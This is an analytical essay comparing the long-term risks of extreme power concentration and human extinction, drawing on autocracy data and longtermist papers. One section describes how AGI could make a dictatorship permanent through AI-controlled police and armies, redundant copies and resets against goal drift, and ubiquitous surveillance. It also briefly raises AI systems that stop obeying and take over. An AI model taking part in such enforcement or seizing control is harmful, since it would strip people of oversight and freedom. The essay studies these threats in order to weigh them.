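Most modern dictatorships have been short. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identify 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as continuing for as long as the same kind of group holds power under the same basic rules, so Iran under the shahs and Iran under the clerics are two regimes, each with more than one leader. The median regime lasted 14 years. For military regimes and personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, the median was 8. About 13% of military regimes fell each year, and about 2% of monarchies. At those rates, 13% of monarchies would survive for a century, but only about one military regime in a million would.

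Regimes last longer when the people who run them have nowhere else to go. Kailitz and Stockemer, in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, find that ruling monarchies and communist regimes were the most durable autocracies between 1946 and 2009. They attribute this durability to nobles and party ideologues sharing the regime's fate.

The fall of an autocracy often doesn't free its subjects. More than half of the breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. Democracy followed less than a fifth of the breakdowns brought about by force, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that came through an election or a change of rules by insiders. Force played a part in more than 80% of the falls of personalist regimes, which are the closest historical match for extreme power concentration. Rebels who overthrew a world dictator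 might therefore replace him with another.

In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at how autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years left office between 1992 and 2019. Of these autocrats, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24% and coups removed 10%. The rest lost power in other ways, such as an election or a civil war.

Protests rarely bring down a regime unless some of its own people desert it. In Burkina Faso, a former loyalist of President Blaise Compaoré founded an opposition party in 2010, soldiers mutinied in 2011, and protests forced Compaoré out in 2014. In Uzbekistan, the security forces obeyed Islam Karimov's order to crush the Andijan protests of 2005, and he ruled until he died.

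Foreign armies have rarely removed dictators since the Cold War, though one did remove Saddam Hussein. They were a greater threat to earlier regimes. Invading armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century.

### What a dictator's death changes

Dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death in office. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a study of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The uneventful succession after Karimov's death in Uzbekistan was typical. Kendall-Taylor concludes in *When Dictators Die* that most changes of leader create an opportunity for regime change, but death in office does not. Even personalist regimes survive the leader's death about 80% of the time, a researcher says in Meduza's *A very grim portrait*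 (2023). The people around the leader want to keep their positions, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. There are exceptions. After Guinea's president Sékou Touré died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded his party and abolished the constitution.

Assassination seems to work differently. Because luck often decides whether a bullet hits, Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss*, compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy. Perhaps this is because the ruler's circle has no time to prepare for an assassination, whereas it has years to prepare for the death of a sick old ruler.

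A ruler's death can also change what a regime does without ending it. The Soviet Union became less repressive under Khrushchev after Stalin died. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression usually eases in the five years after a long-serving autocrat leaves. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Over many generations, such changes could turn a cruel regime into a tolerable one even if nobody overthrew it.

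Immortality would stop this gradual change, but by itself it would not keep most dictators in power for much longer. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Forethought cites, suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people didn't age, because most lose power in other ways first. Immortality would add much more time if technology had also removed the other dangers. Suppose that each year a ruler has an 8% chance of being overthrown and a 4% chance of dying. He would rule for about 8 years on average, or 12.5 if he couldn't die. If the chance of overthrow fell to 0.1%, he would rule for about 24 years on average if he could still die, and 1,000 if he couldn't.

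### How advanced AI could close the exits

Dictators fall when officials and soldiers stop obeying them, so AI would protect dictators most by replacing those people. MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and give the AGI command of the police and the army, whose robots would also obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that didn't. The government would store copies of the AGI in many places in case of accident or attack. To check whether the AGI's goals had changed as it learned, the government could start up an original copy and consult it.

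Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in their Forethought paper how such a system could avoid drifting. Computers can preserve data almost perfectly by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, the chance that most of them are wrong is about one in 100,000. It is harder to stop an AI from acquiring new goals through learning, which can happen even if the hardware works perfectly. A regime could reset its AI systems often and have less experienced ones supervise the others. It could also put each difficult question to many fresh copies, giving each a different summary of the facts. If some argument would still change their values, the regime could keep them from encountering it, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

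A popular uprising would have little chance against police who never refused an order. The regime would probably also find out about it in advance. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI watch one person day and night would cost almost $90,000 a year, and watching everybody would cost about seven times the world's income. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, a regime could watch everyone on Earth for about 7% of the world's present income.

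Eventually a regime might not need to watch anybody, because its subjects could be designed to support it sincerely. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks people will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler could also design an heir who shared his values exactly, or never need one because medicine had stopped him from ageing. MacAskill also imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind to a computer and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

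A world government would have no foreign enemies. If several powers remained, they could use AGI to enforce a permanent treaty, provided each could verify what the others' AI systems would do. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to hit precise targets from light-years away, while the defenders could shelter behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever settled a star system first might be able to keep it forever.

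New inventions and natural disasters have also upset old regimes. Inventions would stop causing trouble at technological maturity, the point at which people have discovered essentially everything they ever will. Natural disasters are rare, but they matter over very long periods. Ord put the existential risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. A civilisation of AI systems could be much tougher. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and machines running on nuclear power would need neither.

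### What could still bring a regime down

These arguments show that a very long-lasting regime may be possible, not that it is likely. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident about a regime that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could forbid all change. They also think a society that is stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, unless it meets aliens, but they admit they cannot identify every possible source of drift.

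Technical drift is a serious objection because nearly all the protections depend on AI systems with exactly the goals their makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to build such systems. Majority voting also works only if mistakes are independent. A thousand copies of one AI have the same flaws, so they might all make the same mistake in a new situation, and the original copy would make it too. But such a failure wouldn't necessarily free anyone, because AI systems that stopped obeying a dictator might take over themselves.

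The rulers could also fall out with each other. After ruling Kazakhstan for 29 years, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies. If ten people shared control of an AI army, each would have reason to fear the other nine. They might ask an AGI to enforce a power-sharing agreement, but they would first have to agree on its terms. Even an army of copies of Stalin might split, because each would want comfort and safety for himself.

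New technology would be most dangerous to a regime in its early years. Once a government controlled nearly all the world's AI, it could usually exploit an invention faster than any rebels could. But Finnveden and his co-authors are unsure about cybersecurity. A hacker who disables one army in a world of separate governments leaves the others working, but if a single system runs every army and police force, one successful attack might disable them all.

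Rivals could also return. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them, and nobody can test whether star systems would be different. Distant settlers might stop obeying Earth if their AI systems' goals drifted. A regime might also meet aliens at least as powerful as itself, though Hanson and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 200 million years.

Finally, the ruler might change his mind. An immortal ruler would have endless chances to give up power, but also to make that impossible. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so a zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion. Suppose that each decade there is a 1% chance that the ruler gives up power for good and a 2% chance that he makes his rule irreversible. Even if he lives forever, the chance that he ever gives up power is then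 only one in three. These odds would be better if almost nobody wanted to build an institution whose goals they could never change themselves, which Finnveden et al. think is possible.

### The chance of lasting a thousand years

Historical data give a rough idea of how long a world regime would last if AI changed nothing. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the rate for monarchies, it would have a 13% chance of surviving a century (0.98^100) and about a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving 1,000 years.

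But the possibility of AI armies and immortal rulers means we should not be certain that the 2% rate applies. Suppose we are 90% confident in it and think there is a 10% chance that the regime will never fall. The chance of the regime surviving 1,000 years is then 0.9 × 0.000000002 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the regime is permanent. The table also shows the result for a 1% chance of permanence.

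| Length of time | Chance of survival if the 2% rate is certain | With a 1% chance that the regime never falls | With a 10% chance that the regime never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 13% | 14% | 22% |
| 200 years | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| 1,000 years | Two in a billion | 1% | 10% |

We can therefore learn a lot from past dictatorships about a regime's first century, but almost nothing about its chance of lasting a thousand years. Studying hundreds more regimes could improve the 2% estimate but would hardly change the last row, which depends on the 1% or the 10%. Those figures are guesses, because no regime has ever had both obedient AI and no rivals. If two people's guesses differ by a factor of ten, their estimates of the chance of a very long tyranny will too.

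The example leaves out regimes that are very durable but not permanent. A regime with a 0.1% chance of ending each year would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. To have a good chance of lasting a billion years, a regime would need an average yearly risk of ending below about one in a billion. This difference matters to longtermists because a thousand years of tyranny, though horrific for everyone who lived under it, would take up only a millionth of the next billion years if humanity then recovered completely.

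If a regime survived its first century, people should become more pessimistic about ever escaping it. In the example where a regime starts with a 10% chance of being permanent, that chance rises to 46% after 100 years and 86% after 200, because most regimes that could fall would have fallen by then.

### Does everything except extinction wash out?

According to MacAskill, one of the most common objections to working on anything but extinction is that other effects don't last. Empires and religions come and go, and a dictatorship's effects might fade so much over a million years that nobody could have predicted whether it would make the future better or worse. On this view, extinction is the one reliably permanent event, so the graduate should take the job in pandemic prevention.

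MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue. He compares society to a roulette ball, which bounces around unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest in one slot. The strength of this comparison depends on the evidence that society has stable states to settle into. Much of that evidence is the case for AI enforcement, so someone who doubts that AI can stay loyal for centuries has good reason to doubt his reply too.

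He also argues that the objection, if true, would rule out more than work on tyranny. As with replacement civilisations, anyone who thinks a civilisation run by misaligned AI would be worse than a human one can't refuse on principle to make the same kind of prediction about a dictator. Forethought concludes that people who expect the effects of everything except extinction to fade over time should work on the survival of civilisation, whoever runs it, and give up on AI alignment. They could still reply that AI differs from humans much more than human rulers differ from each other, but that is hard to argue because possible dictators vary so widely.

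A regime could become permanent without being permanently secure at the start. Rulers who are safe for ten years can use that time to make themselves safe for the next twenty, and then use the twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it depends on the danger shrinking fast enough. Suppose the rulers' chance of falling is 20% in the first ten years, 10% in the next twenty and 5% in the next forty, and keeps halving as the periods double. The regime would then have a 65% chance of never falling. If the chance stayed at 20% in every period, only about 11% of such regimes would survive the first ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and all of them would eventually fall.

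Some evidence suggests that holding power helps people keep it. Between 1992 and 2009, thirteen authoritarian leaders extended their term limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that twelve of them then stayed for at least another decade or died in office, and that only Tunisia became a democracy. They also cite research showing that insiders are less likely to remove a dictator the longer he has ruled. But part of this pattern is selection, since a leader strong enough to change the constitution was probably already hard to remove. These leaders also kept power only for decades, so AI would have to make their kind of rule last much longer for it to be permanent.

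MacAskill's more hopeful example is the US constitution. The founders wrote liberal values into it, and some of those values have spread for more than 250 years. If the United States built the first superintelligence and used AGI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future as they wanted. But the constitution also protected slavery, and those protections lasted less than eighty years, so even successful founders can't be sure which of their decisions will last.

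Forethought considers lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures uncertainty as the average squared distance between the possible results and their mean. Suppose the future has an even chance of being worth 100 points or nothing. If events this century change the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%, with equal probability, they will remove about a third of the variance. Much would still be undecided in 2100, but the odds would be very different from today's.

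MacAskill thinks most of this third will come from things other than human extinction and AI takeover. If he is right, someone who worked only on those two risks would miss more than half of what this century will settle. But he doesn't say how much of the third comes from rule by a few, just as he doesn't for his 50% figure for events that change the future's value. He gives no calculation for the third either, so it is a judgement about how soon AGI will arrive and how hard people will try to keep power once they have it.

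## How to combine probability, badness and permanence

If the graduate followed Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, she would try to maximise the probability of a future without existential catastrophe, and would not need to ask how good that future was. But a lasting tyranny that left the future half as good as it could have been might not qualify as an existential catastrophe, and then preventing it would not count under the rule.

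In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that even strong longtermists should reject the rule. They restate it as the testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%.

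With a few modest additions, an assumption called Dichotomy would imply this claim. Under Dichotomy, almost all futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and nothing we do can produce one in between. We could then do much good only by making the good kind of future more likely. Bostrom had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories".

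### Do good civilisations converge?

Dichotomy might be true because decent civilisations keep improving until they are close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes close enough. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

Their main counterexample to Dichotomy is a world dictator. He might learn what is good and not care, or he might commit all his resources to his present aims so that no later moral argument could redirect them. Depending on what he wanted, the result could fall anywhere between the best future and the worst, including the middle range that Dichotomy rules out. The hope that very rich rulers would spend most of their wealth on doing good doesn't answer this objection, because they may be wrong about what is good.

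A reader in the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, defends convergence with a theorem about rational people who share information. If everyone wants to do whatever is right but nobody is sure what that is, pooling their evidence should make their moral beliefs converge, and they would then choose similar futures. The reader accepts that this fails for people with fixed aims, because no evidence will settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

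The theorem also requires people to start from the same assumptions about how likely each moral view is, and people rarely do. Even when the theorem applies, everyone might agree on a mistaken view. A dictator who cared about being right would have a reason to consult others, but he could stop as soon as he disliked what they told him.

### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true if value had a ceiling that most surviving civilisations nearly reached. For example, the value of a future might be tanh(*W*), where *W* is total wellbeing in some convenient unit and tanh is a function that rises steeply and then flattens out just below 1. A future with 2 units of wellbeing would be worth 0.96, and one with 20 units almost exactly 1. Ten times the wellbeing makes the future only 4% better, so nearly all the value comes from getting a large, happy future at all.

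Many people's intuitions fit the idea that value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi admit that no future seems good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed world of a hundred billion happy people for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling would also solve the St Petersburg paradox, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. If value has a ceiling, the largest prizes are barely better than large ones, so the game is worth only a modest stake.

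But the ceiling on value can't be too high or too low. If it is very high, most futures fall far below it. If the world is already close to it, a long future would add little and the case for longtermism fails. A ceiling also makes today's choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Because all wellbeing counts towards the total, the importance of preventing extinction could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. And if the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humans can move the total only a short way along the curve. Over that distance the curve is almost straight, so within humanity's reach, twice as many happy people would again be about twice as good.

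Misery is a worse problem for this defence. If a solar system full of beings in agony became ten times larger, that would seem about ten times worse, however bad it was already. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a technology that would either multiply such a hell by ten or end it painlessly. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, people should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper puts this threshold at below 10%, apparently because it swaps the two probabilities.)

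If there is a low limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, a small chance of an extremely bad future can outweigh everything else. Humanity's descendants could reach about 10²² star systems. MacAskill and Assadi reckon that, on this view, even a one in 10²² chance that those systems end up devoted to misery would make human survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this view should welcome extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

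One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that such hells are likely, because beings who preferred death could end their own lives. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. This is a fair point about free adults, but farm animals can't choose to die, and the owners of conscious software might not let it switch itself off.

### Is the best far better than the rest?

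Another defence relies on how much good each use of resources does. If pleasure is what matters, some arrangement of matter must produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use of resources, whatever it is, "valorium". If valorium is thousands of times better than the other things people are likely to make, a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison, even if everyone in it is content.

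Some descriptions of rare experiences support this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said of the moments before his epileptic seizures that a few seconds of such bliss could be worth ten years of life. If five seconds of it were literally worth ten years of ordinary life, the bliss would be about 60 million times as good per second. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

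Experiments on perception suggest a narrower range. The perceived strength of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. There is some evidence that pleasant feelings work the same way. Both this and the wider range could be true, because holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet either may be many times better than eating ice cream.

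MacAskill and Assadi suggest testing the idea by asking yourself whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would probably choose the ten good years, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But they may not be able to imagine such an experience well enough to judge, and humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, and nobody has the evidence to be confident either way.

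### Dividing up the future

Even if valorium is vastly better than everything else, the future could have middling value because different groups might control different parts of space. If groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources and the rest make things of little value, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value. A treaty that raised the valorium makers' share to 31% would do an enormous amount of good without preventing any existential catastrophe.

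A reader objected that dividing space among a very large number of groups could support Dichotomy. If there were a thousand independent territories, each with a 10% chance of turning out excellent, the share that turned out excellent would nearly always be between 8% and 12%. Almost every future in which humanity survived would then be about equally good, so the main task would be to survive until the division. The objection is right if nothing affects all the territories at once, but events before the division could. A change in moral beliefs that raised every territory's chance from 10% to 20% would double the value of the future, and a dictator who seized everything beforehand could prevent the division.

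Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks it is 50% likely to be true still has to take seriously the 50% chance that middling futures are possible, unless far more is at stake if Dichotomy is true. The strong form of Dichotomy is therefore implausible, because it requires near-certainty about convergence, the shape of value or the merits of an unknown substance.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

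Some defenders of Maxipok think the paper attacks a stronger claim than the one Bostrom made. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Cotton-Barratt points out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less useful than other rules. Before replacing it, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that some exist. He considers the paper's suggestions a start, but says the paper doesn't show that following them would do more good than following Maxipok.

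Cotton-Barratt also prefers a weaker form of Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value that was otherwise possible. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and preventing them would already be part of following Maxipok. So large a loss is more plausible under rule by a few than under most other lock-ins, since a ruler might leave the rest of the galaxy empty. Someone who expects that kind of ruler would have no reason under Maxipok to prefer work on extinction, and would have to choose between the two risks by comparing their probabilities.

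Another reader argued that Maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. That is a good reason to use Maxipok in diplomacy, but a weaker reason to use it when choosing a career, which doesn't require anyone else's agreement.

### Splitting an action's impact in two

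MacAskill and Assadi's formula makes it possible to count both kinds of benefit. Let Px be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x, and Kx the expected value of the future if she takes it and no catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for a baseline in which she wastes her time or money. The impact of x is then:

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

An action's existential impact (the left-hand part) comes from changing the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its trajectory impact (the right-hand part) comes from changing the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided.

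Reducing extinction risk can lower the expected value of the future, as the Strong World Government case shows. In this case, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but it would also make civilisation less diverse and more authoritarian, which would lower its value by 5% at all future times. The probability of survival rises from Pb = 0.99 to Px = 1, and the value of the future if we survive falls from Kb = 1 to Kx = 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government makes things worse in expectation, although it is the right choice under Maxipok.

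The result depends on how long the damage lasts. If the 5% loss had a one-in-five chance of being permanent and otherwise soon faded, the expected loss would be 1% and the two options would be equally good. A terrorist risk above 5% would justify the government even if the damage were permanent. But a 10% chance that the government became a lasting tyranny, making the future worth half as much, would by itself produce the 5% loss, and Caplan would probably put that chance higher.

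The formula can mislead in two situations. First, it sets the value of every existential catastrophe at zero, so it treats a universe full of torture like an empty one. Anyone who thinks a cruel tyranny would be worse than extinction has to add a term for how bad each catastrophe is. Second, rescued worlds may be worse than average. Forethought's *Better Futures* credits Philip Trammell with observing that a world in need of rescue is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly run. If an action raises the chance of survival from 98% to 99%, but the rescued worlds are worth only 0.5, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is about −0.005, because the average surviving world is now slightly worse, so the net benefit is about half of what the existential impact alone suggests.

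*Better Futures* also uses this kind of arithmetic to show how much better the future could be. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then achieve 10% of the best feasible value, removing all the risk would gain 2% of that value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. With a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 1% of the best, the second gain would be 9,801 times the first. But most of the 72% gain in the first example would not come from preventing dictatorship, since a future with distributed power might also fall far below the best.

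### Comparing the two risks

A direct comparison of extinction with extreme power concentration needs five inputs. The expected loss from extinction is its probability times the share of value that no replacement civilisation makes up. The expected loss from power concentration is its probability, times the chance that it is permanent, times the share of value lost if it is. Every input in this table is illustrative, and each row changes only what it names:

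| Illustrative case | Expected loss from extinction | Expected loss from power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% × 25% = 0.5% | 10% × 10% × 50% = 0.5% |
| Nothing replaces humanity | 2% × 100% = 2% | 0.5% |
| Permanence is 40% likely | 0.5% | 10% × 40% × 50% = 2% |
| Both of these changes | 2% | 2% |
| Replacements make up only a third of the value | 2% × 67% = 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Power concentration is 3% likely | 0.5% | 3% × 10% × 50% = 0.15% |
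| Lasting rule is worse than an empty universe | 0.5% | 10% × 10% × 150% = 1.5% |

At the starting point, three quarters of the value is replaced after extinction, and the two risks are equally large. If nothing replaces humanity, extinction counts four times as much. If permanence is 40% likely, power concentration does. The two risks break even when:

probability of extinction × share not replaced = probability of concentration × chance of permanence × share lost

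The graduate should average the chance of permanence over everything she considers possible, so if she thinks 1% and 40% are equally plausible, she should use 20.5%. She should also check whether the inputs are correlated. In the starting case, half the possible rulers might be ruthless, with an 18% chance of permanence and 90% of the value lost, and half might be mild, with a 2% chance of permanence and 10% lost. The average chance of permanence is still 10% and the average share of value lost is still 50%, but the expected loss rises from 0.5% to 0.82% because the worst rulers are also the most likely to stay in power.

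All these losses exceed 0.1% of the future's expected value, MacAskill and Assadi's threshold for a "grand challenge" that longtermists should consider working on. But they apply the threshold to how much the decisions surrounding an event could change that value, which is less than the full loss because nobody can eliminate either risk completely.

### Counting the same disaster twice

Some disasters involve both power concentration and extinction. A reckless leader might use unreliable AI to seize power, then lose control of the AI and cause human extinction. Suppose the chance of power concentration is 10%, the chance of extinction is 2%, and the chance of this scenario, which is included in both figures, is 1%.

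Simply adding the two expected losses gives 1%. Counting each future once gives slightly less:

- Extinction without power concentration loses 1% × 25% = 0.25%.
- Power concentration that ends in extinction loses 1% × 25% = 0.25%.
- Power concentration without extinction loses 9% × 10% × 50% = 0.45%.

The total is 0.95%. The overlap affects the value of prevention much more than it affects this total. Preventing all power concentration would avoid the last two losses, a gain of 0.7%. Preventing all extinction would gain only 0.45%, because some people would survive to live under a lasting dictatorship. Each figure is correct for one kind of prevention alone, but their sum, 1.15%, is more than the total loss.

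A broad definition of existential catastrophe can cause the same mistake. If the definition includes lasting tyranny, Pb already includes it, so also using it to lower Kb would count it twice.

### How other moral views change the inputs

On a person-affecting view, replacement civilisations make no difference, because they would not help the people who died. Permanence matters only within the lifetimes of people alive today, though technology could make those lifetimes extremely long. With the same illustrative probabilities, expected deaths from extinction are 160 million (2% of eight billion). The risk of power concentration is equally bad in expectation if power concentration would take away, on average, a fifth of the value left in each person's life (10% × 20% = 2%). A world regime as murderous as the Khmer Rouge would reach that level through killing alone, but one that kept its subjects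 comfortable might fall far short of it.

On suffering-focused views, lasting rule by a few can be a greater loss than extinction. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a report written to criticise work on extinction, suggests that extinction may be the lesser evil given how bad the future could be. For example, the future might contain 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering under distributed power, and 0.7 and 0.2 under lasting rule by a few. With equal weights, these futures are worth 1 and 0.5, as at the starting point of the table. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, they are worth 0.1 and −1.3. Extinction then loses only 0.1 if nothing replaces humanity, while lasting rule loses 1.4. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness.

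On justice-based views, how people treat each other matters as well as results. The philosopher Beckstead explicitly set such considerations aside when he argued that shaping the long-term future is overwhelmingly important. Including them makes power concentration seem worse and its permanence matter less, since a coup wrongs people even if the new regime treats them well or soon falls. But killing eight billion people is also a terrible injustice, and MacAskill thinks special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Justice can also limit what people may do to reduce a risk. Someone might refuse to impose Strong World Government on unwilling nations even if the risk of extinction were 10% and the arithmetic supported it.

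### Deciding between moral views

Many people are unsure which of these views is right. One method is to act on the view that seems most plausible, but someone who is 51% confident in it would then ignore the alternatives, despite thinking there is a 49% chance that one of them is right. Another is to average the value of each option across the views, weighted by how likely each view is to be correct. This needs a common scale, and there is no obvious way to compare the values a total utilitarian assigns with those assigned by someone who focuses on suffering.

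In this illustration, the total utilitarian gives a good future 100 points, an empty one 0 and a cruel tyranny −100, while the suffering-focused person gives them 10, 0 and −1,000. One project turns a one-in-a-million chance of an empty future into a chance of a good one. Another does the same for a one-in-five-million chance of a cruel tyranny. On the total view, the project on extinction is better, by 100 to 40 millionths of a point. On the suffering-focused view, the project on tyranny is better, by 202 to 10. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely would get these averages, in millionths of a point on the total utilitarian's scale:

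| What both views are assumed to agree on | Project on extinction | Project on tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between the best future and an empty one | 100 | 1,030 |
| The gap between an empty future and the worst one | 51 | 30 |
| The gap between the best future and the worst one | 51 | 40 |

The same beliefs about the world and the same confidence in each view lead to different choices under different methods. MacAskill and Assadi list these methods and two others. One sets the variance of value across outcomes equal on every view. The other gives an everyday difference, such as whether someone stubbed a toe today, the same value on every view. They report no consensus on which method is correct, or on whether comparing value across views is meaningful.

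Some methods also let extreme views dominate the probability-weighted average. For example, someone might give a 10% chance to a view on which the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses, and a 1% chance to one on which it is 100,000 times better. The less likely view contributes ten times as much to the average. If this pattern continues through ever more extreme views, with confidence always falling more slowly than the stakes rise, the average grows without limit.

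A sensible compromise is to compare the options on several scales. If the same option wins on all of them, she doesn't need to know which scale is right. If not, she can give more weight to options that do reasonably well on every view she takes seriously, and be suspicious when one view determines the choice only because its numbers are enormous. She can also rule out actions that are gravely wrong on any of these views.

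### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

One could object that this arithmetic makes guesses look like knowledge. If each of the five inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio between the two expected losses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Finding that one risk is twice as large as the other would then mean very little. Calculations can also make terrible ideas seem justified, such as welcoming extinction because of a one in 10²² chance of hell. MacAskill says in *Better Futures* that he is not arguing for abandoning common sense, especially when abstract arguments recommend something that seems harmful.

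Sometimes it is unclear whether an action would raise or lower a risk. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the newsletter version of the paper, objected that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. Some think slowing AI development would reduce it, while others think responsible developers should continue and solve alignment before reckless ones build something dangerous. Better estimates of the size of each risk would not settle that dispute.

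People who refuse to use numbers still have to choose, and their choice implies some view about the same inputs. Writing the inputs down shows which disagreements matter. Suppose two people put the probability of power concentration at 8% and 10%, and the chance that it would be permanent at 1% and 40%. The first disagreement changes the expected loss by a quarter, and the second changes it by a factor of forty. They should spend their time arguing about whether AI can keep a regime in power for millions of years, not about the exact probability of a coup. The arithmetic is useful for this even when the results are too close to rank the two risks reliably.

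### Criteria for the comparison

Someone comparing the two risks should ask:

1. How likely is each outcome, counting every route to it but no disaster twice?
2. What is the average chance that rule by a few would be permanent, across all the estimates that seem plausible?
3. How much value would be lost compared with the future that would otherwise have happened, and could the result be worse than an empty universe?
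4. If humanity died out, what might replace it, and how good would the replacement be?
5. Would reducing one risk increase the other, as in Strong World Government?
6. Whose lives count, how much more does suffering matter than happiness, and is domination wrong even when its victims are comfortable?
7. Does the answer stay the same on other moral views that seem reasonably plausible, and on different ways of comparing them?
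8. Which input would reverse the answer if it changed, and how good is the evidence for it?

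## What one more person's work would change

Work on extinction is a much larger field than work on power concentration, so others may have already taken the best opportunities and one more person could add little. Immunisation, for example, saves a huge number of lives, but one more donor may add little because governments and large foundations already pay to immunise most of the world's children.

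### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks down the good that an extra person does into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, which for a risk is its expected loss. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people already work on the problem, since one more person is a 2% increase in a field of 50 but a 0.07% increase in a field of 1,500.

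80,000 Hours thinks returns are usually logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the workforce solves about the same share of the problem. Going from 50 people to 100 then achieves as much as going from 1,500 to 3,000. If a problem has expected loss *L*, a doubling solves a share *s* of it, and *N* people already work on it, one more person is worth

*L* × *s* × log₂(1 + 1/*N*), or roughly 1.44 × *L* × *s* / *N*

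The value of joining is therefore proportional to the expected loss and inversely proportional to the number of people already there. Suppose two risks have equal expected losses, and a doubling would solve 10% of either. The next person solves about 0.29% of the problem in a field of 50, and about 0.0096% in a field of 1,500, so she does 30 times as much good in the small field. Other assumptions give different results:

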